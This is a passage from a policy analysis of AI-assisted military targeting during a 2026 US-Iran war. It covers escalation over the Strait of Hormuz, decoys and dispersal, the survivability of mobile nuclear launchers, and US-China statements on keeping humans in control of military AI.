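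Two other facts make the pace of strikes less likely to be the main cause. Iran widened the war and closed the strait within the first two weeks, when American forces were probably still striking many fixed sites that planners had listed years before. The United States also could have bombed Iran very heavily without AI, as it did Iraq in 2003.

Iran's motives also suggest that it escalated because the regime was under threat. CSIS's *Iran’s Strait of Hormuz Gambit and the Limits of U.S. Military Power* argues that the war was existential for Iran's rulers, while most Americans would rather forget it. Iranian leaders therefore believed they could bear the pressure longer. The strait also gave them their best leverage. War on the Rocks' *What’s Going On In Iran?* notes that Iran was unusually weak before the war because its regional allies had lost power, its economy had declined and it had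 faced major protests. With few other ways to hurt the United States, its leaders had good reason to attack shipping whether the bombing was fast or slow.

Iran reduced tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz without having to stop every ship by force. In *The Hormuz minefield* (2026), published on 13 March, Talmadge wrote that traffic had plummeted over the previous week after Iran threatened any vessel that tried to pass. She also told reporters that the war was partly about "re-establishing Iranian deterrence for the next war" (*Weakened by war, Iran hits back by strangling a vital waterway* (2026)). Iran had been attacked twice in nine months, so its leaders had reason to try to deter a third attack. In another interview, carried by MIT Center for International Studies, Talmadge said the Trump administration had "very seriously underestimated" Iran's willingness and ability to close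 the strait.

The return to fighting in July is further evidence that escalation did not depend on the pace of bombing. The main campaign had ended three months earlier. In late June, Fortune's *Iran is forcing the U.S. into an escalation trap* (2026) described a growing "shadow war" over the strait that threatened the ceasefire, and the June agreement collapsed soon afterwards. American strikes were not overwhelming Iran's leaders at the time, so the leaders had weeks to consider their actions.

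AI may still have led Iran to escalate sooner. It helped American forces destroy ships, launchers and air defences faster, which may have convinced Iran's leaders sooner that they could not compete militarily, and so led them to close the strait earlier. Estimating how much earlier would require Iranian records of when the leaders decided to close it and what they then knew about their losses.

### Restraint under fast bombing

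Both sides also held back at important moments. The United States did not bomb Iran's power plants in April, and it did not invade. CSIS attributes some of this caution to Trump's worry that even limited deaths among American ground troops could be a political disaster for him. Teams in Lin-Greenberg's wargames were also sensitive to American deaths, which made them much more willing to escalate. A president who avoids sending troops therefore also avoids one of the most likely causes of a larger war.

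Fast strikes did not prevent diplomacy either, since the two governments accepted the April ceasefire while American forces were still striking hundreds of targets a day.

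## Could AI targeting make relations between states less stable?

Strategists call relations between two states stable when neither side sees much to gain from striking first or from rushing to build more weapons. Iran's ministers had hours to react to the first strikes of the 2026 war. Other governments that fear a similar campaign can spend years preparing for it, and their preparations can make relations less stable even if no attack comes.

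### How weaker states prepare

Dispersing forces and digging in are old defenses against air attack, and they worked fairly well for Iran in 2026, when it soon regained access to most of its missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz. An attacker can keep tunnel entrances shut only by bombing them repeatedly, and AI only slightly reduces the number of weapons this takes. Hiding also limits the defender, because a launcher can't fire while it is in a tunnel.

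Defenders can deceive the targeting software with decoys. In the earlier example of software scanning 100,000 vehicles, careful reviewers ended up with about 650 targets, of which 600 were real launchers. If the defender adds 1,000 dummy launchers that get past both the software and the reviewers as often as real ones do, the list grows to about 1,250 targets, and fewer than half are real. The attacker then needs nearly twice as many weapons to destroy the same 600 launchers.

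Both armies in Ukraine have used dummy weapons throughout the war, and the strongest armed forces now worry about concealment too. In *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, Wermeling (2026) questions whether the mobile missile launchers of new US Army and Marine units could survive against China, and thinks countering Chinese reconnaissance may prove crucial.

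Iran also attacked radars that guide American interceptors, as The War Zone's *Iranian Attacks On Critical Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call* describes. In early March 2026, Iranian drones attacked an air base in Jordan. The type of radar at issue sits on a trailer but is not meant to operate on the move, according to The War Zone, so Iran had little need for machine learning to find one.

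A state that can't protect its forces can instead threaten something the attacker's economy needs. Admiral Cooper told American lawmakers in May that Iran's threats alone were "clearly heard by the merchant industry and the insurance industry", Local 10's *The Latest* (2026) reports. But few countries border a strait like Hormuz, and closing one also hurts states that might otherwise be sympathetic. After a summit in Beijing that month, the White House said China's president, Xi Jinping, had joined Trump in supporting the reopening of Hormuz, according to The Federal.

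The most dangerous way to prepare for an attack is to build a nuclear weapon. Suppose a government expects to lose 100 units in a conventional attack, a nuclear programme costs 10, and a finished bomb would prevent the attack. Without a programme, the government faces a 30 percent chance of attack over the next decade, an expected loss of 30. If it tries to build a bomb, there is a 25 percent chance that an enemy discovers the work and attacks, so the expected loss is 25 + 10 = 35, and the government doesn't try. If cheaper strikes raise the chance of attack to 60 percent without a programme and 40 percent with one, the expected losses become 60 and 50, and trying to build a bomb becomes the better choice.

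Faster targeting probably raises both chances, so a lot depends on whether outsiders can find a secret programme. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) describes a race between technologies that help a state build weapons unseen, such as computer simulation and 3D printing, and those that help others detect the work. If the first group improves faster, secret programmes become more likely to succeed. The paper's simulations mostly show growing uncertainty about which side will be ahead.

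Iran's record since 2025 looks more like keeping the option to build a bomb than rushing to build one. Its parliament voted to suspend cooperation with inspectors after the first war, and it kept its enriched uranium through the second, but in June 2026 it renewed its pledge not to build weapons. AI did not create these incentives, as Iran designed its dispersed command system in 2005 with American air power in mind. AI mainly increases the threat to forces that rely on movement, because planners could always list fixed sites by hand.

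### Finding missiles that move

Nuclear deterrence depends on a second strike capability, meaning the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. This also limits ordinary coercion. In an interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment explains that threatening a nuclear power's territory or the survival of its regime risks a nuclear response, however strong the attacker's other forces are. Software that could find all of an opponent's nuclear weapons would therefore aid coercion far more than Maven has.

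Russia and China carry some of their nuclear missiles on trucks, which hide under netting and bridges or in tunnels and move in short bursts, often at night. AI could help find them. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepts than its analysts can review, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives engineers pictures for training recognition software. A faster search also shrinks the area an attacker has to hit. A launcher moving at 40 km/h could be anywhere within 20 km after half an hour, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If software cuts the time between sighting and impact to ten minutes, the area shrinks to about 140 square kilometres. But doubling the launcher's speed quadruples the area, so the defender can recover much of the loss with faster trucks.

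The attacker also has to destroy nearly every launcher. The table shows the chance that none survives, assuming that whether one launcher is destroyed doesn't affect the odds for the others.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | 20 launchers | 100 launchers | 300 launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | Almost 0 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 74% |

In practice, failed strikes tend to happen together, since one good decoy design or a night of jamming could save dozens of launchers at once. This makes destroying every launcher more likely than the table suggests, but it also makes a large failure more likely. Small arsenals are the most exposed, so governments with a few dozen launchers and no submarines at sea should be the first to worry.

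In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that even large arsenals could become vulnerable by the mid-2030s. He contends that disarming strikes have been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that a country with a large AI lead could automate the engineering work that makes military hardware costly. It could then afford radar satellites to watch mobile launchers and look for submarine wakes, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of space-based interceptors for any missiles that escape. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale notes that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime, so tracking matters only once an alert sends them out.

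American interceptors are far from being able to stop Russia's missiles, which number in the hundreds. Pimpale counts 44 interceptors today, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. Firing four at each of ten missiles would stop all ten only about two times in three.

Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, expect concealment to keep pace with detection. Seawater blocks radar, modern submarines are very quiet, and each can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one submarine could be fatal. An attacker can't rehearse against the real targets, and a president would have to trust an untested system to have found every one. MacDonald's *Hide and Seek* studies how space-based radar might track mobile missiles, and Lalwani cites his later work on countermeasures, some as simple as netting over roads. In a crisis, the defender could also attack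 the satellites.

The main disagreement is about cost. Pimpale's argument works best where both sides build expensive machines, such as missiles and interceptors, and only one side's get cheaper. It applies less well to netting and dummy trucks, which a country without advanced AI can already make cheaply. But Pimpale is right that a lead too large for the defender to answer in time would change the situation. The American navy tracked Soviet submarines rather well for parts of the 1960s to 1980s, which shows that such a temporary lead is possible and that a government may choose not to use it.

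Fear of a disarming strike may lead states to react long before anyone can carry one out. Pimpale expects them to build more weapons, threaten each other's satellites, and rely more on launch on warning, which is firing when sensors report an incoming attack, before anything has landed. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, argue that the same technologies can both threaten and protect weapons, since better sensing exposes mobile ones while better deception, warning and communications help them survive.

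### More states with precise weapons

AI targeting is also spreading through alliances. The Washington Institute reports that US Central Command used a tool similar to Maven to help Saudi Arabia develop targets in Yemen, and announced a joint military AI task force with the United Arab Emirates, the first such US task force with a single partner. Weaker states and armed groups mostly rely on cheap drones and missiles for precision. When The War Zone examined the attacks on radars, Iran and its allied groups had hit targets in 12 countries.

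Cheap precision helps defenders because invading armies have to move in the open, and a drone that costs a few hundred dollars can destroy a vehicle worth millions. It may also deter attacks. In the bargaining model, if a weaker state's new missiles raise the stronger state's cost of war from 0.2 to 0.3 of the prize, the stronger state lowers its demand from 0.70 to 0.65 and the chance of war falls from 25 to 12.5 percent. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* accepts that states may use the new technologies to restore a balance that others have upset, but finds it unclear how they would do so.

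The same weapons give more governments and groups a way to attack. If precision halves the chance of war in each dispute but triples the number of disputes in which someone can strike at long range, the number of wars rises by half. An armed group with drones may also be harder to deter than a government, because it has less that an opponent can threaten to destroy.

Both arguments can be true, because precision has made it harder to take territory in Ukraine and easier to damage targets almost everywhere. This suggests fewer successful invasions and more exchanges of strikes that settle little, roughly as Gartzke predicted for wars fought by machines.

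Cheap weapons can also affect the nuclear balance between other states. In 2024 a Ukrainian drone attacked a Russian radar site that gives early warning of missiles. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, but damage to such a radar could make Moscow less sure whether a nuclear attack was under way.

### Which remedy fixes which problem

Human approval of strikes guards against unintended attacks but does little for stability between states, because knowing that an officer approved each strike doesn't reassure a government whose missiles are being destroyed in their shelters. It doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since people approved the attack on the school at Minab.

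A minimum review time would make approval more meaningful, and even an hour per target would use little of the labour Maven saves. Commanders would reasonably want an exception for launchers about to move, and would be tempted to apply it too broadly. Reviewers would also need a source other than the target database to check.

Checking results after strikes can also help correct leaders who think a campaign is going better than it is. Analysts could investigate a random sample rather than every strike. If 2 percent of strikes hit the wrong kind of target, a random sample of 100 would have an 87 percent chance of including at least one such error. Commanders could require a check like this every few days before approving the next target list.

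Limits on automated launch are meant to stop a false warning from becoming a nuclear war. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand, or Perimeter, to retaliate automatically if the country's leaders appeared to be dead. But a government that expects to lose its missiles within minutes has the strongest reason to automate launch, so it will be the most reluctant to accept these limits. Caps on tracking satellites or interceptors would address the fear of losing those missiles. Pimpale doubts that the leading country would agree to such caps, because only the lagging side would gain.

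Crisis channels help a government tell an accident from an attack. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), US and Chinese experts warned in September that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing with minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. A phone call can't prove that the interference was an accident, but it costs almost nothing and doesn't require either side to reveal how its software works.

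The other remedies are hard to verify. Cold War treaties relied on satellites to count missile silos, but nobody can tell from outside whether an officer studied a target for an hour or approved it in 45 seconds. States should adopt review times and damage checks for their own benefit, but an opponent has little reason to believe that a state follows them.

### What governments have agreed

No treaty governs AI targeting. In 2023 United Nations members voted 164 to 5 for a non-binding resolution on autonomous weapons, with Russia against and China abstaining. According to Breaking Defense, China's definition of such weapons covers only systems that humans can neither oversee nor shut off, which excludes nearly every weapon an army might want. Maven would fall outside even a broad definition, because people approve its strikes.

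Voluntary agreements have lost support. More than 60 countries, including the United States, signed the text from a 2024 Seoul summit on responsible military AI. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 participating countries signed, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that neither the United States nor China, the two largest military powers, joined. The head of the UN's disarmament research institute told an audience in Beijing that a global convention was unrealistic for now, the South China Morning Post reported, though he thought countries broadly agreed that the laws of war apply to AI weapons and that humans must control the use of force.

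The United States and China have made more progress with each other, at least in their stated commitments. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published the commitment (Reuters, *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons*, 2024). In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, which CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) treats as the basis for further cooperation. After a summit in Washington in September, the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

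The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two ways: that humans should be involved in "any" military decision AI makes, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

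The first version would require a person to approve every strike. Under the second, a president could order a campaign and let software approve all 13,000 targets. Neither version would have changed the war on Iran, where people ordered the campaign and approved the strikes.

China's account is narrower still. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions. The agreement Bessent described may still exist as a private understanding, though a similar discrepancy after the May summit is a reason for caution. The White House said then that the presidents had agreed Iran could not have a nuclear weapon, but the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* found that Chinese statements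 did not affirm this.

No public source defines "involved", either. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* raises a similar problem with nuclear forces, to which the United States, Russia and China are all adding AI without having agreed on what human control means in practice. China's military newspaper has long insisted that AI cannot replace commanders, but Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that this position will last.

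CNAS (2026) had proposed in May that the two governments send experts to work out what human control of nuclear weapons requires. It also proposed extending their talks to conventional weapons, partly because AI was already helping to plan strikes in the Middle East and Ukraine. Following this proposal would be the natural way to turn Bessent's sentence into a rule. The presidents expected to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
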